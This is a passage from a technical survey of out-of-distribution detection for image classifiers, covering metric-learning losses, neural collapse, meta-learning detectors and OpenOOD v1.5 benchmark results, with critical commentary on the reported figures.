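For the first kind of split, Masana and colleagues grouped signs that look very similar, such as all the speed limits or all the turning arrows, and made each group either entirely known or entirely unseen. A random split can make the left-turn sign known and the right-turn sign unseen, though they differ only in which way the arrow points. If no two known signs differ in that way, the network can classify all of them without a feature for direction, and the contrastive loss does not push it to learn one. The right-turn sign can then land in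 the middle of the left-turn cluster, however tight that cluster is.

Masana and colleagues also added outliers to the loss. They pushed each outlier at least m away from known images but did not pull the outliers together, since they do not form a class. On the random splits, using signs from other classes as outliers lowered FPR95 on unseen signs from 21.1% to 16.3%, while using background patches lowered it only to 20.4%. As with outlier exposure, the training outliers had to resemble the test ones to help much.

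The contrastive network classified traffic signs about as accurately as the cross-entropy network. On CIFAR-10, however, the version trained with outliers was only 54.0% accurate, compared with 80.1% for the classifier used with ODIN. Masana and colleagues suggest giving one network two branches, one trained with cross-entropy to predict labels and the other trained with metric learning to reject inputs from unseen classes.

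### Prototypes, centres and anchors

A network can also compare each image with one prototype per class, which removes the need to choose pairs or triplets. The usual prototype loss turns distances into probabilities,

p_c(x) = exp(−τ d_c) / Σ_k exp(−τ d_k),

where d_c is the squared distance to the prototype of class c and τ controls how sharply the probabilities change. Training then applies cross-entropy to these probabilities.

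Like softmax over logits, this probability depends only on differences, in this case between squared distances to the prototypes. Squared distances of 1 and 4 give the same probabilities as 101 and 104, so a detector that uses this probability as its score does not measure how far the image is from both prototypes.

The center loss penalises that distance directly. It is the average squared distance between each training image's features h and the prototype m_y of its class:

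L_center = mean ‖h − m_y‖².

This loss would be zero if the network mapped every image to the same point, so training also needs a loss that keeps the classes apart.

Class Anchor Clustering (CAC) combines the two aims in the space of logits. Miller and colleagues fix one centre per class before training, each on its own axis at a distance of 10 from the origin. With three classes, the centres are (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). If d_j is the Euclidean distance from an image's logits to centre j, the loss for an image of class y is

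L = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(d_y − d_j)) + λ d_y,

with λ = 0.1. The first term makes the correct centre the nearest one. The second continues to pull the image inwards after that. For example, a cat with logits (8, 0, 0) is 2 from its own centre and 12.8 from the others, so the first term is only about 0.00004 while the second is 0.2. After training, each centre moves to the average logits of the training images that the network classified correctly.

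The detector multiplies each distance by the probability that the image belongs to some other class, and uses the smallest product:

S(x) = −min_j d_j (1 − q_j), where q_j = exp(−d_j) / Σ_k exp(−d_k).

The cat above scores −0.0001, while an image halfway between two classes, at (5, 5, 0), scores −3.5. Distance from the centres has little effect on the score when one class is clearly the nearest, although Miller and colleagues write that images are more likely to be rejected the farther they lie from the centres. An image with logits (40, 0, 0) is 30 away from the closest centre and still scores −0.0008, so any threshold loose enough to accept slightly ambiguous known images will accept it too.

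On Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unseen ones, the full CAC loss had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.717 for its first term alone and 0.749 for its second. This was only slightly better than center loss, which reached 0.765 with the same network and fixed centres. CAC's AUROC fell to 0.764 when the network learned the centres during training. Fixed centres also roughly halved the number of training epochs, but they place cats as far from dogs as from trucks. Miller and colleagues accept that this may keep the network from learning more meaningful features.

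Their main comparison shows a much larger gap on Tiny ImageNet, where CAC scored 0.760 and the softmax score 0.577. A weak baseline may explain much of this gap. Wang and colleagues also split Tiny ImageNet into known and unseen classes, and their ordinary ResNet-18 reached 0.798, although their network and training differed. Even with CAC, known and unseen images had heavily overlapping distances to the nearest centre. The overlap was 0.913, compared with 0.984 for cross-entropy, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions.

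### CIDER

Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that tight classes are not enough and that the classes must also be far apart. Their method, CIDER, gives every feature vector a length of 1, so that all features lie on a sphere and only the angles between them matter. Each class has a prototype μ_c, also of length 1, which is a running average of the feature vectors z of its images. The method combines a compactness loss and a dispersion loss:

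L_comp = mean over images of −log[exp(z·μ_y/τ) / Σ_j exp(z·μ_j/τ)],

L_dis = mean over classes i of log[(1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(μ_i·μ_j/τ)].

Because all the vectors have length 1, each product is the cosine of an angle. The compactness loss moves an image towards its own prototype relative to the others, and the dispersion loss widens the angles between prototypes. Ming and colleagues set τ to 0.1 and give the compactness loss twice the weight of the dispersion loss.

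Suppose the cat and dog prototypes are 60° apart and a fox lies halfway between them, 30° from each. A detector that accepts anything within 35° of a prototype accepts the fox. If training widens the angle to 90° and the fox stays halfway, it is 45° from each and the detector rejects it. But the fox may not stay halfway, because the training data contains no foxes.

Ming and colleagues measured these angles on CIFAR-10 for CIDER, cross-entropy and the supervised contrastive loss (SupCon), which pulls together images of the same class without using prototypes. The last column shows how much farther unseen images lie from their nearest prototype than known images do, averaged over five OOD datasets.

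| Training loss | Between prototypes | From known images to their own prototype | Extra angle for unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| SupCon | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

CIDER's classes are barely tighter than SupCon's, so the wider angles between prototypes probably explain most of its advantage. These angles can't widen much further, because the average angle between ten prototypes cannot exceed about 96°. The extra angle was only 31.4° for CIFAR-100 images, which are the most similar to CIFAR-10.

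With CIFAR-100 as the known classes and nearest-neighbour distance as the score, CIDER had an average FPR95 of 46.9%, compared with 60.2% for SupCon. Much of the gain came from LSUN, where FPR95 fell from 49.0% to 16.2%. On Places365, FPR95 hardly changed and AUROC fell from 0.776 to 0.734.

Testing the losses separately shows a similar pattern. The compactness loss alone gave an average AUROC of 0.857, and adding the dispersion loss raised it to 0.877. The dispersion loss alone gave 0.541 and an accuracy of 2%, since it places the prototypes without making images match them. But adding dispersion lowered AUROC on two of the five datasets, including from 0.796 to 0.734 on Places365. None of the five is a near-OOD set for CIFAR-100, so this comparison doesn't measure how much CIDER helps with unseen classes similar to those in CIFAR-100.

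### Four training objectives on the same network

Genç et al. compared four general-purpose objectives under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol. They trained a ResNet-18 five times with each objective on each of three sets of known classes. The objectives included cross-entropy, triplet loss with a margin of 1, and prototype loss with a small amount of center loss.

The fourth, average precision (AP) loss, trains each class's output to rank that class's images above all others. For each image of the class, one computes the share of images ranked at or above it that belong to the class, and averages these shares. If a batch contains two cats and the cat output ranks them first and third, the shares are 1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 5/6 and the loss is 1/6.

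The table gives the averages over the five runs.

| Known classes | Objective | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 94.95% | 0.8823 | 0.9098 |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.56% | 0.8885 | 0.9225 |
| CIFAR-10 | Prototype | 95.06% | 0.8787 | 0.9128 |
| CIFAR-10 | AP | 94.93% | 0.8880 | 0.9234 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.10% | 0.8094 | 0.8046 |
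| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.00% | 0.7695 | 0.8050 |
| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | 78.18% | 0.7995 | 0.7985 |
| CIFAR-100 | AP | 77.21% | 0.7932 | 0.7768 |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.66% | 0.8354 | 0.9116 |
| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.12% | 0.7444 | 0.8470 |
| ImageNet-200 | Prototype | 86.07% | 0.8078 | 0.8973 |
| ImageNet-200 | AP | 86.71% | 0.8247 | 0.9054 |

On CIFAR-10, triplet loss had the best near-OOD AUROC, but it beat cross-entropy by only 0.006. On ImageNet-200, its AUROC was 0.091 lower than cross-entropy's, while the standard deviation across runs was at most 0.002 for either objective. Its accuracy there was also more than 18 points lower, so the network had learned poor features for both classification and rejection.

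Genç et al. suggest that useful triplets are harder to find when there are many classes. The batch sizes make this plausible. If batches are random, an image has about 13 others of its class to pair with in a CIFAR-10 batch of 128, but only about one in an ImageNet-200 batch of 256.

Each objective used its own scoring rule, so the table does not isolate the effect of the loss. The triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training image. Cross-entropy and AP used the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is low when one class dominates. The prototype networks used a softmax over distances, taking its entropy on CIFAR-10 and its largest probability on the other two datasets. That softmax discards the overall distance to the prototypes, which the center loss had trained the network to keep small for known images. A different score might therefore have ranked the objectives differently.

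The experiment also used only one architecture and a modest search over settings. Genç et al. left out objectives that need large batches or special augmentation, as contrastive methods often do, so their results do not contradict those for CIDER. Their results still show that putting distances into the loss is not enough by itself to beat cross-entropy.

### Neural collapse

Cross-entropy can produce tight classes too, through the neural collapse that MahaVar exploits. Papyan and colleagues first described it in 2020, and Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties:

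1. The features of all training images in a class converge to the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible. The cosine between any two is then −1/(K − 1), so three classes form an equilateral triangle.
3. The final layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The classifier picks the class with the nearest mean.

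Full collapse requires training well past the point where the network classifies every training image correctly, but Kim and Yoon note that the trend appears earlier and across many architectures. CIDER's two losses directly encourage the first two properties.

Several detectors use this geometry without retraining. *NECO* (2023) measures how much of a feature vector's length lies in the subspace that known images occupy. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) combines a feature vector's length with how well it lines up with the final layer's weights. Both rely on unseen images not fitting this geometry.

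### The dispute over tight classes

Harun and colleagues argue that collapse helps detection. Across the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, stronger collapse correlated with better detection (0.77). Layers also differ in depth and in what they represent, so this is weak evidence that collapse caused the improvement. In a more direct test, they fixed the weights of the projector, two extra layers placed before the classifier, in an evenly spread arrangement instead of training them. This made the classes cluster more tightly and lowered average FPR95 over eight OOD datasets from 74.0% to 65.1%. It also reduced the error on known classes from 15.1% to 12.6%, so better classification may explain part of the gain in detection.

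Some of their other results do not fit the rule that tighter classes are better. A projector with one layer instead of two gave slightly tighter classes, but its FPR95 was 87.4%. On a small vision transformer, their full method left the classes looser than ordinary training did, but FPR95 still fell from 90.2% to 83.2%.

Harun and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the frozen features to recognise the classes in the OOD datasets. Its average error was 41.9% with features from before the projector and 66.4% with the more collapsed features after it. The collapsed features had lost information that distinguishes new classes from one another, even though they were better for rejecting those classes.

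Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that such losses can also ruin detection. They study networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides or satellite photographs. Suppose one feature separates two types of tissue and a second records whether the image looks like a slide at all. The second feature has the same value for every training image, so it does not help classification, and training tends to suppress it. A street photograph that would have had features (0.9, 5) may then get (0.9, 0), close to a tissue class at (1, 0).

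They prove that nearest-neighbour and logit-based scores cannot separate known from unseen images well if both kinds have similar features along the directions that distinguish the classes and vary little in other directions. A similar argument applies to Mahalanobis distance. Packing known images tightly makes detection easier if unseen images still vary in those other directions, but detection fails when the network suppresses that variation in unseen images too.

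Yang, Kar and colleagues found that in six of the eight datasets they tested, nearly all the variation in the features lay in about as many directions as there were classes. To restore some variation in other directions, they trained the network to reproduce the part of DINOv2's output that remains after removing the directions that separate the known classes. DINOv2 is a model trained on many kinds of images. On ResNet-50s, this training lowered average FPR95 on images from other domains by 11.6 percentage points for Mahalanobis distance, 10.8 for ViM and 12.9 for nearest neighbours, without reducing accuracy.

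This is fairly strong evidence that the lost variation matters, because it covers several datasets and detectors. But the network also gained knowledge from DINOv2 that it could not have learned from its own training images, so the improvement does not come only from undoing collapse. DINOv2's own features, used alone, had an FPR95 of 1.1% on images from other domains but 81.2% on unseen classes from the same domain, where a detector needs features that separate the classes.

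*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) makes a related argument, that concentrating variation in a few directions leaves a classifier blind to simple geometric structures.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without center loss. The average AUROC was 0.9483 without center loss and 0.9366 with it, although center loss slightly improved accuracy. The comparison used one random seed. Ray repeated only the version with center loss, and its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0085 over five seeds, not much smaller than the difference of 0.0117 between the two versions.

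The detector also had a final stage trained on 5,000 SVHN images and random noise, and two of its three test sets were other SVHN images and the same kind of noise. The third set, 50 classes from CIFAR-100, was not used in that stage, so it is the fairest test. On that set, the AUROC was 0.9079 without center loss and averaged 0.8930 (standard deviation 0.0039) over five runs with it. Center loss may therefore have hurt detection in this system, but a single run without it is too little to support a general rule.

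The effect of collapse also depends on the detector. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* reports that scores based on prototypes or class boundaries did relatively better on more collapsed networks, while scores based on gradients or on reconstructing the features did relatively better on less collapsed ones. It also notes that collapse often appears on training images but not on test images, so a new image of a known class may lie well outside the class's tight cluster.

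Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who carried out that analysis, used eight measures of collapse to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors for a new network. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 and tested it on ResNet-18s. The best detector on the shortlist came 55–80% closer to the best one available than the strongest single fixed choice did. However, this comparison counts only the best detector on the shortlist, and a designer without OOD images would still have to guess which one that is.

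## Meta-learning detectors that adapt to new sets of classes

The detectors described so far assume that the known classes stay the same and have plenty of training images, but neither is true for some systems. Iwata and Kumagai (2022), in *Meta-Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Density Estimation in Latent Space*, give the example of a newly opened factory that needs to recognise its own types of manufacturing failure, and notice new types, before it has collected many examples. Older factories may have a lot of data, but about different failures.

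Five images per class are too few to train a deep network from scratch or to estimate how hundreds of features vary within a class. Meta-learning compensates by training the network on episodes built from other classes with plenty of images.

### One episode, step by step

Many of these methods use miniImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes with 600 images each. Researchers usually train on 64 of the classes, tune on 16 and test on the other 20. A training episode with five known classes goes like this:

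1. Draw ten of the 64 training classes at random. Five of them count as known in this episode and five as unseen.
2. Take five labelled images of each known class. These 25 images form the support set.
3. Take other images from all ten classes. These form the query set.
4. In the inner step, adapt the detector to the support set, for example by averaging the features of each class to get five prototypes. This step uses no images of the unseen classes.
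5. In the outer step, run the adapted detector on the query set, compute a loss for its mistakes, and update the network's weights to reduce that loss.

The next episode draws ten new classes and starts with the updated weights but computes new prototypes. After training, the designer draws five known classes from the 20 test classes and runs only the inner step on their 25 labelled images.

In outlier exposure, if trucks serve as outliers, they do so throughout training, so the network can simply learn to recognise trucks. In episodic training, trucks may be a known class in one episode and an unseen class in the next. The right answer depends on the support set, so the network has to learn to compare images with it.

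### PEELER: raising entropy on the episode's unseen classes

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning*, introduced PEELER. The inner step computes the prototypes, and a softmax over distances to them gives the class probabilities p_k, as in the prototype loss. The outer step minimises

L = Σ_known [−log p_y(x)] + λ Σ_unseen [Σ_k p_k(x) log p_k(x)],

where the first sum runs over query images of known classes and the second over those of unseen classes. The second term is the negative entropy of the probabilities, which is lowest when all five are equal. If an unseen image gets probabilities of (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), its entropy is 1.23, and training pushes it towards the maximum of log 5, or 1.61. At test time, PEELER rejects an image if its largest probability is low.

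Outlier exposure has the same target but a different gradient. The gradient with respect to logit k is p_k(log p_k + H) for the entropy term, where H is the entropy, and p_k − 1/K for outlier exposure. In the example above, the two gradients for the top class are similar, at 0.43 and 0.40. But if the network gives an unseen image a top probability of 0.996 and the other four classes 0.001 each, the top-class gradient is 0.03 for the entropy term and 0.80 for outlier exposure, so the entropy term does little to correct the most confident mistakes.

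PEELER also learns how much each feature should count for each class. Five images are too few to estimate variances reliably, so a second network predicts a weight for every feature from each support image, and PEELER averages the weights over the class. The distance is a Mahalanobis distance with a separate diagonal covariance for each class.

The following table gives the AUROCs for five known classes from miniImageNet. All the networks are ResNet-18s.

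| Detector | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes only | 0.589 | 0.660 |
| Prototypes and entropy loss | 0.609 | 0.679 |
| Prototypes and predicted weights | 0.587 | 0.665 |
| PEELER (all three) | 0.617 | 0.699 |
| OpenMax | 0.589 | 0.675 |

The predicted weights helped little without the entropy loss. Even with five examples per class, a random unseen image scored higher than a random known one about 30% of the time.

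With one example of each known class, PEELER's AUROC rose from 0.617 to 0.750 when the number of known classes increased from five to ten, but its accuracy on known classes fell from 58.3% to 41.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a more diverse set of known classes makes the classifier more robust to unseen ones.

They also adapted PEELER to classes with many images. Six CIFAR-10 classes were known, and each training episode treated two of them as unseen. The AUROC for detecting the other four classes was 0.840, compared with 0.789 for an ordinary softmax classifier. But a prototype network without the entropy loss or the learned weights reached 0.829, so most of the gain came from the prototypes. The softmax baseline also looks weak, since Wang and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 scored 0.918 on a CIFAR-10 split, although their training differed.

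In *Reconstruction guided Meta-learning for Few Shot Open Set Recognition*, Nag, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2021) object to equal probabilities as a target for unseen classes, because an unseen class can resemble one known class more than the others. AOE later changed the labels in outlier exposure for the same reason. Nag and colleagues instead train a network to reconstruct a standard image of the input's class, such as the clean drawing of a traffic sign. Reconstruction should fail for an unseen class, so a small classifier uses the reconstruction error, along with the features and class probabilities, to decide whether to reject the input. It learns this from simulated unseen classes, as PEELER does.

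In *One-Class Meta-Learning*, Kozerawski and Turk (2021) point out that PEELER ranks images but has no rule for setting the threshold. It also fails with a single known class, because the softmax probability of that class is always 1. They propose two add-on modules that treat each known class separately. Meta-BCE learns a distance cutoff shared by all classes, while OCML generates a small classifier for each class from its average features.

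With one example of one known class from miniImageNet, the two modules had almost the same AUROC, 0.764 for Meta-BCE and 0.759 for OCML. But Meta-BCE correctly accepted or rejected only 57.6% of images, compared with 68.1% for OCML. AUROC does not measure where the cutoff is placed, and Meta-BCE's was evidently in the wrong place. With five examples, both modules made the correct decision for about 77% of images.

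### OOD-MAML: adapting the weights with generated outliers

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) adapts the network's weights to each new task, whereas PEELER's inner step leaves them unchanged. MAML learns starting weights θ from which one or a few gradient steps on the support set produce a good classifier for that task.

*OOD-MAML* (Jeong and Kim, 2020) applies this to rejection by splitting a task with five known classes into five smaller tasks, each with one known class. In each smaller task, the network only has to classify images as "known" or "unseen". If it adapted only to five images labeled "known", it could learn to give every image that label. OOD-MAML therefore also learns a few fake images labeled "unseen", three or five in the experiments.

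For each class, the inner step works as follows:

1. Adapt the weights with one gradient step on the five real images and the fakes, which gives θ′ = θ − α∇L.
2. Change every pixel of the fakes in the direction that increases the adapted classifier's loss, fake′ = fake + β · sign(∇L). This makes the fakes harder to tell from the known class.
3. Adapt the weights again, with both the original and the altered fakes.

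The outer step tests the result on 25 images of the known class and 25 of other classes, and updates θ, the original fakes and the step sizes β. At test time, the system adapts one classifier per known class. With five known classes, it rejects an image if all five outputs are below the threshold, and otherwise chooses the class with the highest output. The number of known classes can therefore change without retraining. However, the system accepts an image from an unseen class if any one of the classifiers does. If each of the five wrongly accepts 10% of such images and their errors are independent, the system accepts 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of them.

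Jeong and Kim illustrate the effect of the altered fakes with sunflowers as the known class and motorcycles as the unseen one. With only the original fakes, the network gave one motorcycle a 0.987 probability of being a sunflower. The altered fakes lowered this to 0.267. A NeurIPS reviewer of *OOD-MAML* (2020) called the experiment "a bit anecdotal", since it uses a single pair of classes.

On miniImageNet, OOD-MAML rejected far more unseen images than ODIN did, but much of the difference came from a stricter threshold. With thresholds meant to accept 95% of known images, OOD-MAML rejected 67.7% of unseen images, while ODIN on a MAML classifier rejected 12.1%. OOD-MAML was correct on 62.1% of all test images, and ODIN on 51.2%. Since half of the test images were known, OOD-MAML must have accepted only about 56% of the known ones (2 × 62.1 − 67.7), and ODIN about 90%.

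For ODIN on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, this calculation gives an impossible acceptance rate of 105%, so at least some of the published figures are inconsistent. The NeurIPS reviewers had questioned the thresholds in the submitted version, which used different rules for OOD-MAML and competing methods. In the published version, the thresholds are meant to give all of them the same acceptance rate, but the actual rates still differ.

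### Fitting a density to each task

Iwata and Kumagai keep the network fixed during the inner step and fit one Gaussian to the features of each known class. The score is the log density of the resulting mixture,

S(x) = log Σ_k γ_k N(h; μ_k, Σ_k),

where h is the feature vector, and γ_k, μ_k and Σ_k are the share, mean and covariance of class k. An image far from every class gets a low score, which a softmax over prototypes does not guarantee.

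The mean of each class is the average of its support features. The covariance is harder to estimate, because five images vary in at most four directions. If all five labelled cats have the value 2 on some feature, the estimated variance there is zero, and a new cat with a value of 2.5 would be infinitely far away. The method therefore adds β/n to the variance in every direction, where n is the number of examples in the class. With β = 1.25 and n = 5, this adds 0.25, and the new cat's deviation contributes 0.5²/0.25 = 1 to its squared distance. A large β makes all the classes nearly round, as in a prototype network, so their shapes depend less on the few examples.

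The outer step learns β and the network's weights by maximising a smooth version of AUROC on the query set, the average of

σ(S(x_known) − S(x_unseen))

over all pairs of known and unseen images, where σ is the sigmoid function. The inner step has an exact formula and needs no gradient steps, which makes training faster. On Omniglot, training took about 4.6 hours, compared with 13.2 hours for OOD-MAML.

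The experiments compared 14 methods on six datasets, using small networks with three or four layers. Each test task had five known classes with five examples each, and one unseen class. The table gives the AUROC for some of the methods. The Patent dataset contains patent documents, and the Dmoz dataset contains web pages.

| Method | Omniglot | miniImageNet | Patent | Dmoz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
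| Gaussian mixture | 0.992 | 0.673 | 0.873 | 0.828 |
| The same, trained for classification | 0.990 | 0.621 | 0.824 | 0.785 |
| Prototypes, softmax score | 0.888 | 0.577 | 0.737 | 0.705 |
| OOD-MAML | 0.982 | 0.672 | 0.810 | 0.767 |
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 0.989 | 0.520 | 0.875 | 0.826 |
| One Gaussian for all classes | 0.989 | 0.539 | 0.878 | 0.828 |

On miniImageNet, the Gaussian mixture and OOD-MAML nearly tied, and on the two text datasets a single Gaussian that ignores the class labels did as well as the mixture. Training for rejection instead of classification helped on all four datasets, but it also reduced accuracy on the known miniImageNet classes from 60.2% to 55.5%.

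### What carries over to new classes

Training episodes can teach a network to reject only the kinds of unseen classes they simulate. PEELER and OOD-MAML draw the simulated unseen classes from the same dataset as the known classes, and their main few-shot tests draw the real unseen classes from that dataset too. Good results on these tests don't show that the detector will reject other kinds of images. For example, a network that learned to tell dogs from trucks and sofas may still fail to distinguish two species of moth.

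In a harder test, Iwata and Kumagai trained on miniImageNet, then used CIFAR-10 classes as known and SVHN house numbers as unseen, and also ran it with the two datasets swapped.

| Method | CIFAR-10 known | SVHN known | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes with ODIN | 0.799 | 0.199 | 0.998 |
| Prototypes, softmax score | 0.565 | 0.369 | 0.934 |
| OOD-MAML | 0.669 | 0.656 | 1.325 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.619 | 0.989 | 1.608 |

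If a detector ignored the support set and always scored photographs above house numbers, its AUROCs before and after swapping the known and unseen sets would sum to 1. The sum for the prototype network with ODIN is very close to 1, so it seems to have learned to accept photographs like those in miniImageNet, whatever the known classes are. The Gaussian mixture adapted much better, but its AUROC of 0.619 with CIFAR-10 as the known set is poor.

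The threshold may not carry over to new classes either. Jeong and Kim set theirs to accept 95% of known images in tasks built from the training classes. In tasks built from new miniImageNet classes, it accepted only about 56% of known images, if their figures are right. With five examples per class, a designer has too few spare images to correct the threshold.

More varied training classes should help, and on Omniglot the Gaussian mixture's AUROC rose with the number of training classes. PEELER also had some success outside its training setting, when Liu and colleagues used it to find video frames in which a given object was absent. With the smallest number of labelled frames, it misclassified an average of 5.9 frames per category, compared with 11.1 for an earlier method that also needed examples of irrelevant frames.

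### Known classes that change in appearance

Covariate shift can happen gradually, as when a self-driving car goes from daylight into fog. *Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) treats each stage of such a change as a task. Its method, MOL, splits the network into a feature extractor, a small adapter and a classifier.

The inner step updates only the adapter and the classifier. It trains them on the original labelled images while making the network's outputs on new unlabelled images follow a similar distribution. It also generates outliers at the edges of the known classes, as VOS does, and trains the network to give them a low energy score. The outer step learns a feature extractor that makes these quick updates work well. During use, the extractor stays fixed and the system adapts with 100 images at each stage.

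In one experiment, the known classes were handwritten digits. MOL trained on labelled upright digits and unlabelled digits rotated by up to 60°, and was then tested on digits rotated by 120° to 174°. The other two experiments used CIFAR images with corruptions such as fog and blur, and tested on types of corruption absent from training. In the table, "simple adaptation" means updating an ordinary network's classifier on the same 100 images. The first three columns of figures give average AUROCs.

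| Known classes | Best detector, no adaptation | Best with simple adaptation | MOL | MOL's FPR95 | MOL's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 0.975 | 0.965 | 0.977 | 11.5% | 35.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.609 | 0.664 | 0.706 | 85.9% | 64.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 0.559 | 0.627 | 0.663 | 88.9% | 57.4% |

MOL had the highest AUROC each time, but on the CIFAR images it still accepted most unseen inputs. On the digits, it rejected unseen images well but mislabeled most of the known ones. Some of this mislabeling may be unavoidable, because a 6 turned almost upside down looks like a 9.

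Wu and colleagues also found that introducing the generated outliers earlier in training improved detection but lowered accuracy. When they started a third of the way through instead of two thirds, FPR95 on one set of unseen images fell from 13.9% to 7.4%, but accuracy on the digits fell from 35.6% to 28.7%.

MOL also assumes that all 100 images used for adaptation come from known classes. A deployed system would have to check this, because if images from unseen classes got into the batch, the inner step would train the network to treat them like known ones.

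### Choosing a detector from past results

In *M3OOD*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) use meta-learning to choose among existing detectors. Each training example is a pair of datasets, one with known classes and a test set that mixes known and unseen classes. They ran nine detectors, including softmax, energy, Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and ViM, on past pairs and trained a regression model to predict each detector's performance from a description of the data. For a new pair, M3OOD selects the detector with the highest predicted performance. This requires the new test inputs but no labels.

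The results on datasets of human action videos show why a choice is necessary. When the unseen actions came from the same dataset as the known ones, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.971 on UCF101 but 0.358 on Kinetics-600, far worse than chance. ViM scored 0.977 and 0.755.

M3OOD had the best average rank among 11 selection methods, but its advantage over two earlier ones, ARGOSMART and ALORS, was not statistically significant. Ten of the 12 test pairs use either HMDB51 or Kinetics-600 as the known data, so the results are weaker evidence than 12 independent tests would be. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do worse when past datasets are scarce or not closely related to the new one.

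### Anomalies of types absent from training

*A Multi-directional Meta-Learning Framework for Class-Generalizable Anomaly Detection* (Roy, Mili and Boker, 2026) trains an anomaly detector in episodes. In the inner step, the detector learns from normal data only. In the outer step, it uses 5 to 50 examples of each of several anomaly types to widen the gap in confidence between normal and anomalous inputs. Each episode combines different groups of normal data and anomalies, and the final test includes anomaly types that appeared in no episode.

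Most of the data describe network traffic, with attacks as the anomalies. The method had a higher AUROC than the five other methods on all five held-out attack types. It scored 0.830 on infiltration attacks, compared with 0.757 for the next best method. The gap was smaller on Mirai, a type of botnet attack, at 0.958 compared with 0.947. On heartbeat recordings, the AUROC for a held-out type of irregular beat was 0.89, compared with 0.83.

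These gains may be somewhat overstated. Roy and colleagues describe stopping training when the model does well on both the training and the held-out anomalies, so the held-out types influence the choice of model. Held-out attacks may also share traits with the attacks used in training, so the results provide little evidence about detecting anomalies of a completely different kind. More examples did not reliably improve detection. In one comparison, the held-out AUROC was 0.899 with 5 examples per type, 0.774 with 20 and 0.939 with 50.

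### Fair and missing comparisons

Within each study, the most reliable comparisons are between versions of the same method. The versions of PEELER with and without the entropy loss share the same architecture and data, as do the versions of the Gaussian mixture trained for rejection and for classification. Comparisons with other families of detectors are less informative because most of those detectors were designed for large training sets. OpenMax, for instance, originally fitted its Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances in each class, but a class with five examples has only five distances.

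In *HyperMix*, Mehta, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested several newer detectors on few-shot tasks and found that many of them did no better than the maximum softmax probability. That score and ODIN were the most reliable existing methods. The HyperMix method keeps the softmax score but changes the training. A second network generates the classifier's weights from the support images, and classes left out of a training episode serve as its outliers. They report that this beat the other detectors on miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, a few-shot dataset made from CIFAR-100.

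These methods first train the feature extractor on all the training classes in the ordinary way, so it is unclear how much the episodes add. A few-shot system on miniImageNet needs only 25 labelled images for a new task, but its training classes supply another 38,400. A simple baseline could train an ordinary classifier on those 38,400 images, freeze its features, average the features of the five examples of each new class, and reject inputs that are far from every average. *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning*, *OOD-MAML* and the latent-density study do not report this baseline. Even the Mahalanobis detector in the latent-density study uses a network trained on episodes.

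Some evidence suggests that such a baseline would be strong. In *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Video Classification* (2021), an improved version of an ordinary classifier was significantly more accurate than the leading meta-learning methods. However, that study did not test rejection, and features that work well for classifying new classes may still place inputs from unseen classes among them.

The same three studies also do not compare their detectors with a large general-purpose encoder, such as CLIP or DINOv2, used without further training. That comparison would need new data, because the miniImageNet classes come from ImageNet and a large encoder was probably trained on many pictures of them, including pictures of the classes that the test counts as unseen.

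## How the families compare on the same models

Published results for different detectors usually come from different networks, test sets and amounts of tuning, so readers can't use them to rank the families. OpenOOD v1.5 removes most of these differences. Zhang and colleagues ran nearly 40 methods on its four standard benchmarks, and none performed best on all four.

### Results on OpenOOD v1.5

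The table gives AUROCs on three of the four benchmarks. The first eight detectors all use the same ordinary classifiers, which are ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. CIDER and outlier exposure each need their own network.

| Detector | Family | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
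| Maximum softmax | Outputs | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy score | Outputs | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.825 | 0.909 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| ReAct | Outputs | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.819 | 0.923 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | Outputs | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Mahalanobis | Distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.619 | 0.747 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | Distance | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.826 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
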